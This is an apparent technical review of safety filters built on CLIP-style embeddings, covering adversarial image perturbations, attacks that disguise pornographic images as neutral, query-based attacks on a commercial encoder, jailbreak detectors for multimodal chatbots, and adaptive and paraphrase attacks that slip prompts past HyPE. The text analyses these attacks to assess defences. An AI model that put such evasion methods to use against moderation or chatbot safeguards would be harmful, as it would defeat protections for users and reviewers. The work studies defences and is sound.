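The main weakness of extracting an image's text and classifying it separately is that this depends on accurate text recognition. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) tested a text-only hate detector on a standard set of memes. Its F1 score was 0.408 with correct transcriptions but 0.320 with text that software had extracted from the images. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings scored 0.556 without any transcription, and 0.569 on memes collected from Pinterest. Text recognition and text models have both improved since 2021, so extraction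 errors probably lower the score less now. But the CLIP classifier outperformed the text-only detector even when the detector had correct transcriptions, which suggests that the pictures also carried useful information.

A filter can use both the writing and the rest of the picture. When a text detector finds writing, the operator can send the words to a text model and score the image twice, once as uploaded and once with the writing blurred. In the worked example with equal weights, both pictures score 0.21 as uploaded. After blurring, the harmful picture scores 0.30 and the harmless one scores 0, so the second score separates them. The text model can still judge whether the alarming words are a threat. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on a harm filter, though Hufe and colleagues' blurring results are encouraging.

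When the detector misses text, the text model never receives it, and the text stays in the picture, where it can still sway the image score. An uploader who knows how the system works would look for writing that people can read but the detector misses. The operator should keep the score for the unblurred image as a backup and measure how often the detector misses writing in real uploads, especially handwriting and less common scripts.

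Separate scores also miss memes in which a harmless caption becomes hateful because of the picture behind it. A multimodal model that reads the picture and words together could check for this, but it would need more computation. If a service's uploads resembled LAION-2B, more than half would contain writing, so the operator might reserve the joint check for images with several words or those whose score changes sharply after blurring.

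## Testing against small deliberate changes to an image

A perturbation is a small deliberate change to an image's pixels. People may not notice it, though they can see a word written on a picture. Attackers can use perturbations to plant hubs in someone else's bank or to change the score of their own upload. They have to control the image file, so the main targets are services that accept uploaded pictures.

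### Why a small change can move an embedding far

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing any value by one step raises or lowers the photo's similarity to some text by 0.000002. If someone changes every value by one step in the direction that raises the similarity, the effects add up to 150,528 × 0.000002 = 0.30, which is about the same as the similarity between a photo and its caption in CLIP. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, with a typical total of √150,528 × 0.000002 = 0.0008.

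In general, if gᵢ is the effect of colour value i and δᵢ is the change to it, then for small changes

change in similarity ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible effect is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The gᵢ together form the gradient. If the encoder is public, an attacker can compute the gradient and see which way to change every pixel. Keeping the filter's reference points secret gives little protection, because the attacker can aim for the embedding of any harmless image or text.

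The difference between 0.30 and 0.0008 is also why we can learn little about attacks from tests with random noise. When Chowers and colleagues closed the modality gap, for example, the stability they gained was against random noise.

Contrastive training doesn't prevent these large movements of the embedding, because it only uses ordinary images, which rarely differ by thousands of tiny coordinated changes. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started with a plain grey image and adjusted it until its CLIP embedding was close to that of a real photo. The result looked like noise, so two images can be close in CLIP's embedding space without having anything visible in common.

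### Adversarial illusions

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered images and sounds so that they seemed unchanged to people but had embeddings close to that of an unrelated target. They made these "illusions" by repeatedly adjusting an input to raise the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's. Their main tests used two open encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP, and 100 ImageNet photos, each paired with a random wrong label.

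When each colour value in a photo could change by at most one step, ImageBind matched 93% of the altered photos to the wrong label, and AudioCLIP matched 90%. At four steps, both figures were 100%. ImageBind matched altered photos to the wrong label more often than it matched unaltered photos to the right one, which it did only 67% of the time.

Illusions can also be closer to a text than real pictures of what it describes. In ImageBind, photos and their true labels had an average similarity of 0.29, while illusions reached 0.57 with one-step changes and 0.96 with sixteen-step changes. A filter could flag such high scores, but an attacker can stop before the similarity gets that high. One version of the attack almost always succeeded with an average similarity of 0.26.

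At a moderate perturbation size, ImageBind also assigned every altered sound recording to the attacker's label, although it had never been trained on paired sounds and texts. The attack requires only a shared embedding space, regardless of how the two kinds of input were aligned in it.

### What the attacker has to know

The researchers compared attackers with different kinds of access, allowing changes of up to sixteen steps:

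| What the attacker has | ImageBind | AudioCLIP | Amazon Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder itself | 100% | 100% | not possible |
| Only similar public encoders | 100% | 90% | 3% |
| Only the ability to query the encoder | 98% | 100% | 30% |
| Similar encoders and the ability to query | not tested | not tested | 42% |

Like planted hubs, illusions transferred well only between related encoders. Illusions made on a related CLIP model always worked on ImageBind, while those made on a CLIP model with a different architecture never did. The 90% result for AudioCLIP required preparing each illusion on both types of CLIP model at once, and it applies to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP that was still close to CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the finished version.

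Amazon keeps the design of its Titan encoder secret. The attack took about 18,000 queries per image, even after using similar encoders to get started, but at Amazon's prices this cost only about a dollar. The attacker used the similarity values returned by the queries. An operator can make this harder by hiding scores and limiting repeated uploads of nearly identical images. Zhang and colleagues did not test a filter that reveals only whether an image passed.

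### Effects on tasks the attacker didn't know about

An illusion changes the embedding itself, so it can mislead any system that uses the embedding. Zhang and colleagues passed the ImageBind embeddings of illusions to an image generator that was not used to make the illusions. A separate classifier gave 64% of the resulting pictures the attacker's label and none the original photo's label. For unaltered photos, only 42% of the generated pictures matched the original label, so the illusions steered the generator at least as well as unaltered photos did.

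In another test, the researchers altered thermal images of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun". A language model then generated descriptions of the images from their embeddings. About two thirds of these descriptions included something unsafe (the paper gives both 64% and 68%), compared with none for the unaltered images. Someone could therefore cause a false alarm by altering a harmless picture, and a company that uses one encoder for moderation, search and captions could get the same error in all three.

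The perturbations affected the separate classifier much less. It correctly labelled 77% of the perturbed photos, compared with 85% of the originals. Checking an image with a second, unrelated encoder may therefore reveal many perturbations, unless the attacker has designed them to work on both.

### Attacks on filters for sexual images

Croce and colleagues tested the attack that matters most to a safety filter: disguising a harmful image as a harmless one. Their detector gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a bank of 1,500 pornographic, suggestive or neutral examples. The attacker knew the encoder and had a few neutral images, but had never seen the bank. With changes of up to eight steps, the detector recognised 4.2% of pornographic images, down from 91.6%, and labelled 89% as neutral.

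The researchers then compared several detectors, using only the pornographic and neutral examples. One was LAION's own detector, a small classifier trained on CLIP embeddings, which LAION had used to remove 176 million images from a public dataset. Another used a "robust" CLIP encoder, one trained to resist perturbations:

| Detector | Unsafe images recognised | Unsafe, after attack | Safe images recognised | Safe, after attack |
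|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, robust CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION's detector and robust CLIP together | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

An attacker who also knew the classifier in LAION's detector reduced the detector's result from 28.2% to zero. The robust encoder helped a great deal but performed slightly worse on ordinary images.

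Combining the two detectors made it harder to hide an unsafe image but very easy to cause a false alarm, because fooling either detector was enough to trigger one. People could exploit this by uploading thousands of slightly altered harmless images to overwhelm a service's human reviewers. Builders should therefore test both kinds of attack.

These attacks were adaptive with respect to the robust encoder, since the researchers used its own gradients to attack it. An attacker who also had the bank could target its neutral examples and might do better.

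### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

The usual way to make an encoder robust is adversarial training, which generates harmful perturbations during training and teaches the encoder to resist them. Two established methods fine-tune an existing CLIP model on ImageNet. TeCoA trains it to match each perturbed photo to the correct class name. FARE, which produced the robust encoder in the table above, doesn't use labels. It tries to keep the new embedding of a perturbed photo close to the original CLIP embedding of the clean photo, by minimising

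max ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where x is the photo, φ is the encoder and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. Because FARE stays close to the original space, an operator can keep using stored text embeddings. The thresholds still need checking.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead used adversarial training from the start, on about a billion image–text pairs. They compared their encoder, ΔCLIP, with the others on ImageNet, allowing changes of up to four steps:

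| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP is also a larger model trained on different data, so not all of its advantage comes from the training method. On a set of unusually difficult photos, ΔCLIP was right 46.1% of the time without an attack, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's model. Harmful images may be unusual too, so a builder should measure this loss of accuracy on their own material.

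Robust encoders protect best against perturbations of about the size used in training. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small CLIP model with one-step perturbations on a million image–text pairs from the web, using CLIP's own contrastive loss. Across 14 datasets, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 38.4% under one-step attacks, 21.7% at two steps and 5.9% at four. The original model's accuracy was 2.4% under one-step attacks. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 62.0% to 55.8%. Another method, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), improved on FARE's robustness by an average of 6.4%.

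The same comparison shows the risk of testing with too few attacks. An earlier method, TGA-ZSR, kept about 38% accuracy under each of two standard attacks, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test. Judged on the first two attacks alone, it would have seemed one of the best defences available.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy under one prescribed attack should not be treated as robustness. It proposes checking instead whether the pixels a model is sensitive to follow the visible structure of the image. This check ranked pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time. It could help a builder choose which encoders to test fully, but it doesn't measure how many harmful images an attacker could get past a filter.

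Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that keeping fine-tuning close to CLIP's original space limits robustness. The encoders that worked best in their multimodal models had gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text. An operator who switches to such an encoder would have to recompute the whole bank and reset every threshold.

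Image banks may benefit from robust encoders even when nobody attacks them. Croce and colleagues tested how often encoders matched people's judgments of which of two images was more like a third. Ordinary CLIP did so 87.2% of the time and the FARE version 90.6%. The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes an encoder rely more on features that carry visible meaning.

If a filter compares a picture with its accompanying text, an attacker can alter either one or both. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) made CLIP's text encoder robust as well as its image encoder, but trained the two separately and did not test attacks that change the image and text together.

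### Cleaning the image first

An operator can also try to remove a perturbation before embedding the image, for example with JPEG compression. Zhang and colleagues found that compression cut the success rate of their illusions from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. But when they accounted for the compression while making the illusions, the rates rose to 88% and 94%.

They then tried to detect illusions by comparing each image with slightly altered copies of itself, such as blurred or rotated ones. In ImageBind, ordinary photos had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, while illusions averaged 0.37. Illusions made to survive compression scored 0.78, close enough that they overlapped with ordinary photos.

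Other defences that work at the time of use have the same weakness. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight of them on ImageNet, where they raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 0.6% to between 10.1% and 60.7%. One of them, TTC, scored 35.8%. *ATAC* (2025) tested TTC and its own defence against adaptive attacks, and both lost most of their robustness. Malik and colleagues got good results from random changes to the image, but tested them only against attackers who didn't know about them.

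*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., November 2025) proposes a defence that reconstructs each image ten times with a generative model, runs the rest of the system on each reconstruction and takes the most common answer. The best version uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it with some randomness.

They tested it on ImageBind with illusions from the earlier study, again generating a picture from each embedding. Without the defence, the attacker's label was the classifier's top answer for 62% of the pictures and among its top five for 90%. With the defence, these figures fell to 0% and 2%, and the correct label came first for 43% of the pictures, about the same as for unaltered images without the defence (42%).

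A single reconstruction also reduced the attacker's success to 0% and 2%, so the vote among reconstructions wasn't needed to stop the attack. The vote mainly helped recover the correct label, which came first for only 22% of pictures with one reconstruction. An embedding filter might gain less from the vote, since it needs only a good embedding. The perturbed images' average similarity to the clean originals was 0.82 after reconstruction and 0.78 after JPEG compression.

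Akbarian and colleagues did test one adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimised the perturbation through the autoencoder. None of these attempts reached a similarity of 0.8 to the target text within 3,000 steps, and most stayed below 0.19. That is encouraging, but the test has several weaknesses:

- The cut-off was strict. Attacks on the undefended system succeeded at an average similarity of 0.52, and real photos match their labels at about 0.29.
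- The researchers say that the autoencoder disrupts the gradients. An attack can then fail because its search method works badly, even though an effective perturbation exists. They did not try a search that works without gradients.
- The attacker had to reach one particular target. Someone hiding a harmful image only has to move it far enough from the harmful reference points, which may be easier.

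The paper also assumes that the attacker cannot optimise through the reconstruction model, so the adaptive test was an addition to its main evaluation. The reconstruction took about 0.3 seconds, under 2% of the running time of a system that also generates a picture. It would take up a much larger share of the running time in a filter that only computes embeddings.

A mathematical guarantee that no small perturbation can move an embedding far would be better, but it requires a definition of "small". Zhang and colleagues give examples in which a large change to the pixel values leaves a picture looking the same and a smaller change alters what it shows. No single limit on pixel changes could handle both cases correctly.

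### CIDER: using the change in similarity as a signal

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a method for protecting chatbots that accept images. An attacker can perturb an image so that the chatbot answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers expected such an image to have an embedding unusually close to the request's, and CIDER uses this effect to detect the perturbation.

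They tested this by pairing 40 harmful requests with five perturbed and five ordinary images. The perturbed images were nearly always closer to a given request than the ordinary ones were. But raw similarity varied so much between requests that the two groups still overlapped. For example, an ordinary image might score 0.15 with one request while a perturbed image scored 0.10 with another.

CIDER avoids this problem by comparing each image with a cleaned version of itself. It removes noise from the image in stages and flags it if, at any stage,

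cos(request, original image) − cos(request, cleaned image) > τ

If cleaning lowers the perturbed image's score from 0.10 to 0.05 and leaves the ordinary image's at 0.15, the drops are 0.05 and 0, so one threshold can separate them. The researchers set this threshold, τ, so that 95% of clean images would pass. CIDER then detected 79.69% of 800 perturbed pairs and 93.87% of the pairs from a different perturbation attack. The 800 pairs came from 160 harmful requests with only five images for each, so these figures cover many requests but few separate images.

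CIDER affected ordinary users more than one would expect from the 95% figure. Performance on a general test of chatbots' abilities with images fell by about 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to CIDER refusing every flagged input. The calibration may also have contributed, because it paired clean photos with unrelated harmful requests. People usually ask about something in the picture, and if cleaning blurs that detail, the similarity between the image and the request can drop without any attack. When the researchers passed the cleaned image to the chatbot instead of refusing, usefulness hardly changed, but most of the protection was lost.

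CIDER is designed only for perturbations that an attacker has optimised. Xu and colleagues don't know how well it works against other attacks, such as harmful instructions written in the picture. They also don't report testing an adaptive attack, in which the attacker looks for a perturbation that survives the cleaning, much as the illusions survived JPEG compression.

The formula also detects only images that have been moved towards a harmful text, whereas someone hiding a harmful upload would move it away. Cleaning such an upload should raise its similarity to the harmful text, so CIDER would let it through. An upload filter could flag large changes in either direction, but it would need its own threshold and tests.

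## Training the space to separate safe from unsafe

Training an encoder to resist perturbations limits how far they move its embeddings, but it does not place harmful content in a separate region, because the training includes no measure of harm. Several groups have therefore trained CLIP's encoders, or small networks added to them, on examples labelled safe or unsafe.

### Two versions of one scene

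*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) used ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 groups, each containing a safe image, its caption and an unsafe version of both. Collecting real harmful images on this scale would be unethical and impractical, so a language model rewrote each safe caption around a harmful theme and an image generator illustrated the result. For example, one safe caption describes a tiled bathroom, and its unsafe version adds blood and violence.

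When the safe and unsafe versions of an example share a scene, the encoder has to use whatever else differs to tell them apart. If the unsafe examples mostly showed bathrooms and the safe ones beaches, it could simply learn to recognise bathrooms.

In ViSU, however, safe and unsafe examples also differ in origin. Every safe image is real and every unsafe one is generated. Similarly, people wrote the safe captions and a language model wrote the unsafe ones. Signs of artificial generation therefore also distinguish safe examples from unsafe ones.

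The labels are also often wrong, because a harmful theme doesn't guarantee a harmful result. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. *ShieldCLIP* introduces a successor, ViSUv2, with separate labels for each generated caption and image. Only 52.3% of its generated pairs were unsafe in both parts, and another 30.5% had an unsafe caption but a safe image. Software assigned these labels too. In a check of 1,000 pairs, they agreed with the majority of human annotators on 86% of captions and 81% of images.

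Training on such pairs can help a model distinguish harmful from harmless content, but it can't make an image encoder recognize purpose, which a picture alone often doesn't show.

### HySAC: harm as distance from a centre

Poppi and colleagues' encoder, HySAC, starts from CLIP and moves its embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space where a circle's circumference grows much faster with its radius than in flat space. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 in a flat plane, but 2π sinh(5), or about 466, in a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1. This suits hierarchies, because a few general ideas can be placed near the centre, with room farther out for their many special cases.

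HySAC treats unsafe content as a special case of safe content. Its training aims for this order, from the centre outwards:

safe text → safe image → unsafe text → unsafe image

The loss has two parts. The first is contrastive, like CLIP's, but uses hyperbolic distance instead of cosine similarity. It pulls together the matching images and captions within each group of four, including the safe image with the unsafe caption and the unsafe image with the safe caption.

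The second part creates the order. Each embedding q has a cone that opens away from the centre, and its special cases should lie inside. The angle from the middle of the cone to its edge is

ω(q) = arcsin(0.2 / (√κ ‖q‖))

Here κ sets the curvature and ‖q‖ is the length of the embedding's spatial part. With κ at 1 and a length of 0.4, the angle is 30 degrees. If the unsafe caption is 45 degrees from the middle of the safe image's cone, the loss penalises the extra 15 degrees. An embedding between the safe image and the centre gets a larger penalty, so training pushes the unsafe caption outwards. Two similar terms push images farther from the centre than their captions.

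The distance from the centre has a simple meaning. HySAC's last step maps the encoder's output, a flat vector v multiplied by a learned scale, onto the curved surface. The mapped point's spatial part has length sinh(√κ ‖v‖)/√κ, and its distance from the centre is

d = arcsinh(√κ · sinh(√κ ‖v‖)/√κ)/√κ = ‖v‖

So the distance is just the length of the scaled vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, and HySAC uses it to record safety.

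An embedding's distance from the centre also reflects whether it represents an image or a text and how specific its content is. Safe images are meant to lie farther out than safe texts, so one cut-off can't work for both. Poppi and colleagues observed that captions retrieved near the centre are more general and those farther out more specific. A long, detailed but harmless description could therefore look more harmful than a short one.

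### HySAC's results in search and classification

The order lets a search engine redirect an unsafe query. It moves the query's embedding towards the centre, to a distance typical of safe content, and then looks for the nearest items. In the main test, each unsafe query searched a mixture of safe and unsafe items, and only its own safe counterpart counted as correct:

| Encoder | Unsafe caption finds its safe image | Unsafe image finds its safe caption |
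|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP, trained on ViSU to forget unsafe concepts | 8.0% | 19.1% |
| HySAC | 30.5% | 42.1% |
| HySAC without the safe-to-unsafe cones | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| HySAC's method in flat space | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Safe-CLIP's method in hyperbolic space | 5.1% | 9.8% |

HySAC could also still retrieve unsafe content. With the movement reversed, it retrieved the matching unsafe image for 81.1% of unsafe captions, compared with 68.4% for CLIP.

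These queries and items all come from ViSU. Poppi and colleagues also mixed real unsafe photos with ordinary ones and searched them using ViSU's unsafe captions. When the unsafe photos were mostly of nudity, HySAC returned a safe image for 96.2% of queries, compared with 78.2% for CLIP. With a broader collection that included violence, HySAC's rate was 80.1%, slightly below Safe-CLIP's 83.4%. The improvement over CLIP in these tests can't be explained by signs of artificial generation, because the photos are real.

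*ShieldCLIP* reports a much worse result when HySAC retrieves captions for unsafe ViSU images: the top result was harmful 74.9% of the time. HySAC could not also have found the correct safe caption 42.1% of the time in the same test, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The two tests must therefore have used HySAC differently, perhaps with and without the movement towards the centre.

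HySAC can also classify an image by its distance from the centre alone, as a safety filter would. The results depend heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Nudity photos missed | Mixed set: harmful images missed | Mixed set: harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.53 | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.54 | 40.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

The paper's headline comparison reports 99.5% accuracy on the nudity photos, which matches the result at a cut-off of 0.52, but its error rates on the mixed set match those at 0.53. No single cut-off in the table does well on both sets. The nudity test also can't measure false alarms, since its accuracy and miss rate always add up to 100%, as they would if every photo were harmful.

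The mixed set has only 442 images, and the published accuracy on it, 78.9%, doesn't match the error rates, which imply about 88%. A detector could also score well on this set just by responding to people, because the harmless images come from a collection without people, while many of the harmful ones show nudity or violence.

### ShieldCLIP: replacing the unsafe embedding

ShieldCLIP keeps CLIP's flat space and trains the encoders to give an unsafe input the embedding of its cleaned version. If x is an unsafe input, c(x) is the safe counterpart and E₀ is the original CLIP encoder, the new encoder E should satisfy

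E(x) ≈ E₀(c(x))

Safe inputs should keep their original embeddings. When only one half of a generated pair is unsafe, training moves just that half's embedding.

This greatly reduces harmful output from systems that use the embeddings. With ShieldCLIP as its text encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced harmful images for 3.5% of its attempts on I2P, a collection of real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original encoder's rate was 38.1%. To separate the effects of the data and the method, the researchers trained ShieldCLIP and Safe-CLIP on both datasets:

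| Harmful images on I2P | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP, which treats every generated item as unsafe | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP, which uses separate labels | 7.4% | 3.5% |

The newer data and the separate labels both helped considerably, without any change in the geometry. Ordinary ability declined somewhat, with accuracy in recognising food photos falling from 88.1% to 79.5%.

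ShieldCLIP's aim, though, is wrong for a detector. If it worked perfectly, a harmful picture and its safe counterpart would have the same embedding, and no threshold could separate them. A detector might instead measure how far an input's embedding moves from the original CLIP space to ShieldCLIP's, since only unsafe inputs should move much. The paper doesn't test this.

### Disciplined Diffusion: a small network on frozen CLIP

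Disciplined Diffusion leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged and passes its embeddings through a small network trained on prompts labelled malicious or benign. The training moves prompts with the same label closer together. For a new prompt, the system finds the 11 nearest harmful examples and the 11 nearest harmless ones, and a second small network turns the two sets of similarities into a score. If the score indicates harm, the system blurs the suspicious parts of the generated image.

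Comparing a prompt with several examples can prevent mistakes caused by a single shared word. *Disciplined Diffusion* describes a harmless prompt that was closest to an explicit example because the two shared a verb. Comparing it with several examples correctly let it through.

On a set of prompts designed to evade filters, the full system removed 92.8% of the nudity that Stable Diffusion would otherwise have produced, compared with 83.2% without the first small network. Labels therefore improved the raw CLIP space, which was already useful when combined with labelled examples. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's main comparison gives 99.5% for what appears to be the same test. Across the thresholds tested, the system flagged at least 91% of prompts, but these tests used only harmful datasets, so they don't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag.

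### HyPE: one radius around harmless prompts

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, built a detector, HyPE, on HySAC's text encoder. HyPE flags a prompt if its embedding lies more than a distance R from the centre. It scores only text, so it can't check uploaded images. HySAC's ordering suggests that images would need a larger R.

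HyPE learns R from the distances dᵢ of n harmless ViSU prompts by minimising

½R² + (1/(nν)) Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ − R)

The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises leaving harmless prompts outside. If R grows slightly, the first term rises at a rate of R, while the second falls at a rate of 1/ν times the share of prompts still outside. At the minimum these rates are equal, so

share of harmless prompts outside = νR

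The researchers set ν to 0.0325. If R were 0.6, about 2% of the harmless training prompts would lie outside that radius. Learning the radius thus amounts to choosing a percentile of the harmless prompts' distances.

Maljkovic and colleagues describe HyPE as trained only on harmless prompts. With ν fixed, HyPE does learn its radius from harmless prompts alone, but they chose ν by testing on ViSU's validation set, which includes harmful prompts. More importantly, HyPE uses HySAC's encoder, which had already learned from ViSU's unsafe captions to push such prompts outwards. HyPE is therefore a one-class detector only in its last step, when it fits the radius.

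The test sets differ in how closely they are related to this training:

| Test set | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ViSU | Same dataset as the training prompts | F1 0.98 |
| COCO | The photo captions from which ViSU's safe half was built | 0.99 of harmless prompts accepted |
| MMA | Separate harmful prompts, with harmless versions by GPT-4.1 | F1 0.95 |
| SneakyPrompt | Separate harmful prompts, with harmless versions made the same way | Precision 0.68, recall 0.93 |
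| NSFW56k | Descriptions that software wrote for explicit images | 0.99 of harmful prompts flagged |
| I2P* | 340 sexual or violent prompts from I2P | 0.66 of harmful prompts flagged |

The results on ViSU and COCO are therefore weak evidence of how HyPE handles unfamiliar material. Its good results on MMA and NSFW56k are better evidence that it recognises openly harmful descriptions from other sources.

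On SneakyPrompt, a precision of 0.68 means that 68% of flagged prompts were harmful. The set has 182 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, so we can work out the false positive rate:

0.93 × (1/0.68 − 1) = 0.44

HyPE flagged about 80 of the 182 harmless prompts, an example of the trouble that one-class detectors have with unfamiliar harmless inputs.

On I2P*, HyPE missed about a third of the harmful prompts. The best of the five other detectors scored almost the same, 0.65, but it also flagged 39% of the harmless COCO captions. *Disciplined Diffusion* suggests that I2P is difficult because its prompts often lead to nudity through references to classical or mythological art, without explicit words, whereas ViSU's rewritten captions usually state the harm. Maljkovic and colleagues found that the words that most influenced HyPE's decisions were mostly openly harmful. They present this as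 evidence that HyPE doesn't rely on irrelevant clues, but it also suggests that HyPE detects harmful wording more than intent.

### An attacker who knows the radius

Maljkovic and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by someone with full access to the encoder and the radius. The attacker searches for a prompt whose embedding points in the same direction as a harmful prompt's but lies inside the radius. This is possible because HyPE's test uses only distance from the centre and ignores direction. A weight controls how much importance the attacker gives to evasion:

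| Weight on evasion | Recall | Attack prompts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 88% |

The researchers reply that prompts become less harmful as they evade detection, and that at high weights they have lost most of their harmful meaning, so HyPE is right to let them through. This is plausible because HySAC's training ties harm to distance from the centre. An embedding that moves inwards should therefore represent something milder, at least to a generator that uses the same encoder.

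But the evidence is a small selection of rewritten versions of one harmful prompt and some generated images. These examples look less harmful at the highest weight than at the lowest. The paper doesn't measure how many of the prompts that pass still produce harmful images, although another of its experiments used software that counts exposed body parts.

This measurement matters most at intermediate weights. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes and remains harmful, so its success rate is the share of prompts that pass multiplied by the share of those that are still harmful. At a weight of 0.5, 65% of prompts pass. If a quarter of those were still harmful, the attack would succeed about 16% of the time. At 0.3, 20% pass, and if half of those were still harmful, it would succeed 10% of the time. These harmful shares are hypothetical, and we can't tell from the examples whether the true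 ones are close to them or near zero. We also can't judge from the wording, because the attack prompts are mostly gibberish even with no weight on evasion.

If the generator uses a different text encoder, such as ordinary CLIP's, a prompt that is mild in HySAC's space might still be harmful in the generator's. An attacker could search for such prompts, but the paper's adaptive attack doesn't attempt this.

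A second test weakens the reply as a general defence. An attacker who can only query the detector uses a language model to paraphrase harmful prompts while trying to keep their meaning. HyPE's recall on ViSU fell from 0.98 to 0.67, and to 0.58 when the attack rewrote more of each prompt. On I2P*, the stronger version got 65% of prompts past HyPE. The other detectors did worse, and some paraphrases may have lost part of their meaning, but this attack doesn't give up harmful content to avoid detection in the way the first one does.

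### How much is geometry, and how much is supervision?

HyPE doesn't need hyperbolic space to make its decisions, because the distance it checks equals the length of a Euclidean vector. Any benefit from the curvature must come from its role in training the encoder.

HySAC's comparisons seem to show that hyperbolic space helps, but a flat-space version might have done much better with its own tuning. The same method in flat space almost never found the safe counterpart, yet Poppi and colleagues ran it with the settings they had used for the hyperbolic version, and the method is very sensitive to them. Even in hyperbolic space, widening the cones by a quarter cut the share of unsafe images matched to their safe caption from 42.1% to 3.6%. The flat version also did worse than the original CLIP on ordinary searches for safe images, which suggests that its training went badly.

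The other comparisons show that curvature alone is not enough. Without the cones HySAC uses to identify unsafe content, hyperbolic space gave little or no advantage over CLIP in finding the right safe image. ShieldCLIP achieved its results in flat space.

Maljkovic and colleagues compare HyPE with a similar detector built on ordinary CLIP, but the published figures for the CLIP detector are inconsistent. A precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.96 give an F1 score of 0.15, not the reported 0.66. Even with correct figures, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the geometry from that of the safety training, because the two detectors differ in both.

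Their nearest-neighbour measurements are more informative. Among about 23,000 safe and unsafe prompts, mostly from ViSU, they calculated the share of each prompt's five nearest neighbours that had the same label. The average was 78% for ordinary CLIP, 91% for HySAC and 60% for Safe-CLIP. CLIP therefore had a real signal of harm before any safety training, at least for captions that state the harm. Training on ViSU strengthened that signal in HySAC, which was trained to separate unsafe content, and weakened it in Safe-CLIP, which was trained to forget unsafe content.

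None of these papers reports results for the simplest baseline, a linear classifier trained on ViSU's labels using the original CLIP embeddings. If that classifier matched HySAC and HyPE on prompts and photos from other sources, developers could detect unsafe content equally well without retraining an encoder or using hyperbolic space.

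## Scoring inputs by their distance from ordinary use

Unlike HyPE, a strict one-class detector trains only on harmless inputs and flags whatever looks unlike them. This is practical because a service has plenty of harmless inputs, while harmful ones are scarce and change as attackers find new methods. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *JailDAM* that builders often have a written policy but no collection of attacks to train on.

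Scoring inputs by their distance from ordinary use relies on the assumption that unusual inputs are harmful. A medical scan is unusual on most services but harmless, and a threat can use an ordinary photo and ordinary words.

The detectors in this section protect chatbots that accept images. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

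### How JailDAM scores an input

JailDAM starts from a list of forbidden categories. Nian and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each category into about 40 short concepts, such as "data breaches" for privacy, and stored their CLIP embeddings in a bank. The system compares the user's text and image with this bank separately. If x is the embedding of the text or the image, pⱼ is the embedding of concept j and d is the number of entries in each, then concept j gets the share

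zⱼ = exp(x·pⱼ/√d) / Σₖ exp(x·pₖ/√d)

As in CLIP's loss, adding the same amount to every dot product doesn't change the shares. An input that matches all the concepts weakly can therefore get the same shares as one that matches them all strongly, so the shares show which forbidden concepts an input resembles most, but not how closely.

The shares then go to an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds them. Nian and colleagues trained it only on harmless inputs. Suppose two of the shares are always equal in harmless inputs. The network can then store one number for both and rebuild (0.5, 0.5) perfectly. If an attack has the shares (0.8, 0.2), the network can get no closer than (0.5, 0.5), so the average squared error is 0.09. JailDAM uses this reconstruction error as its score.

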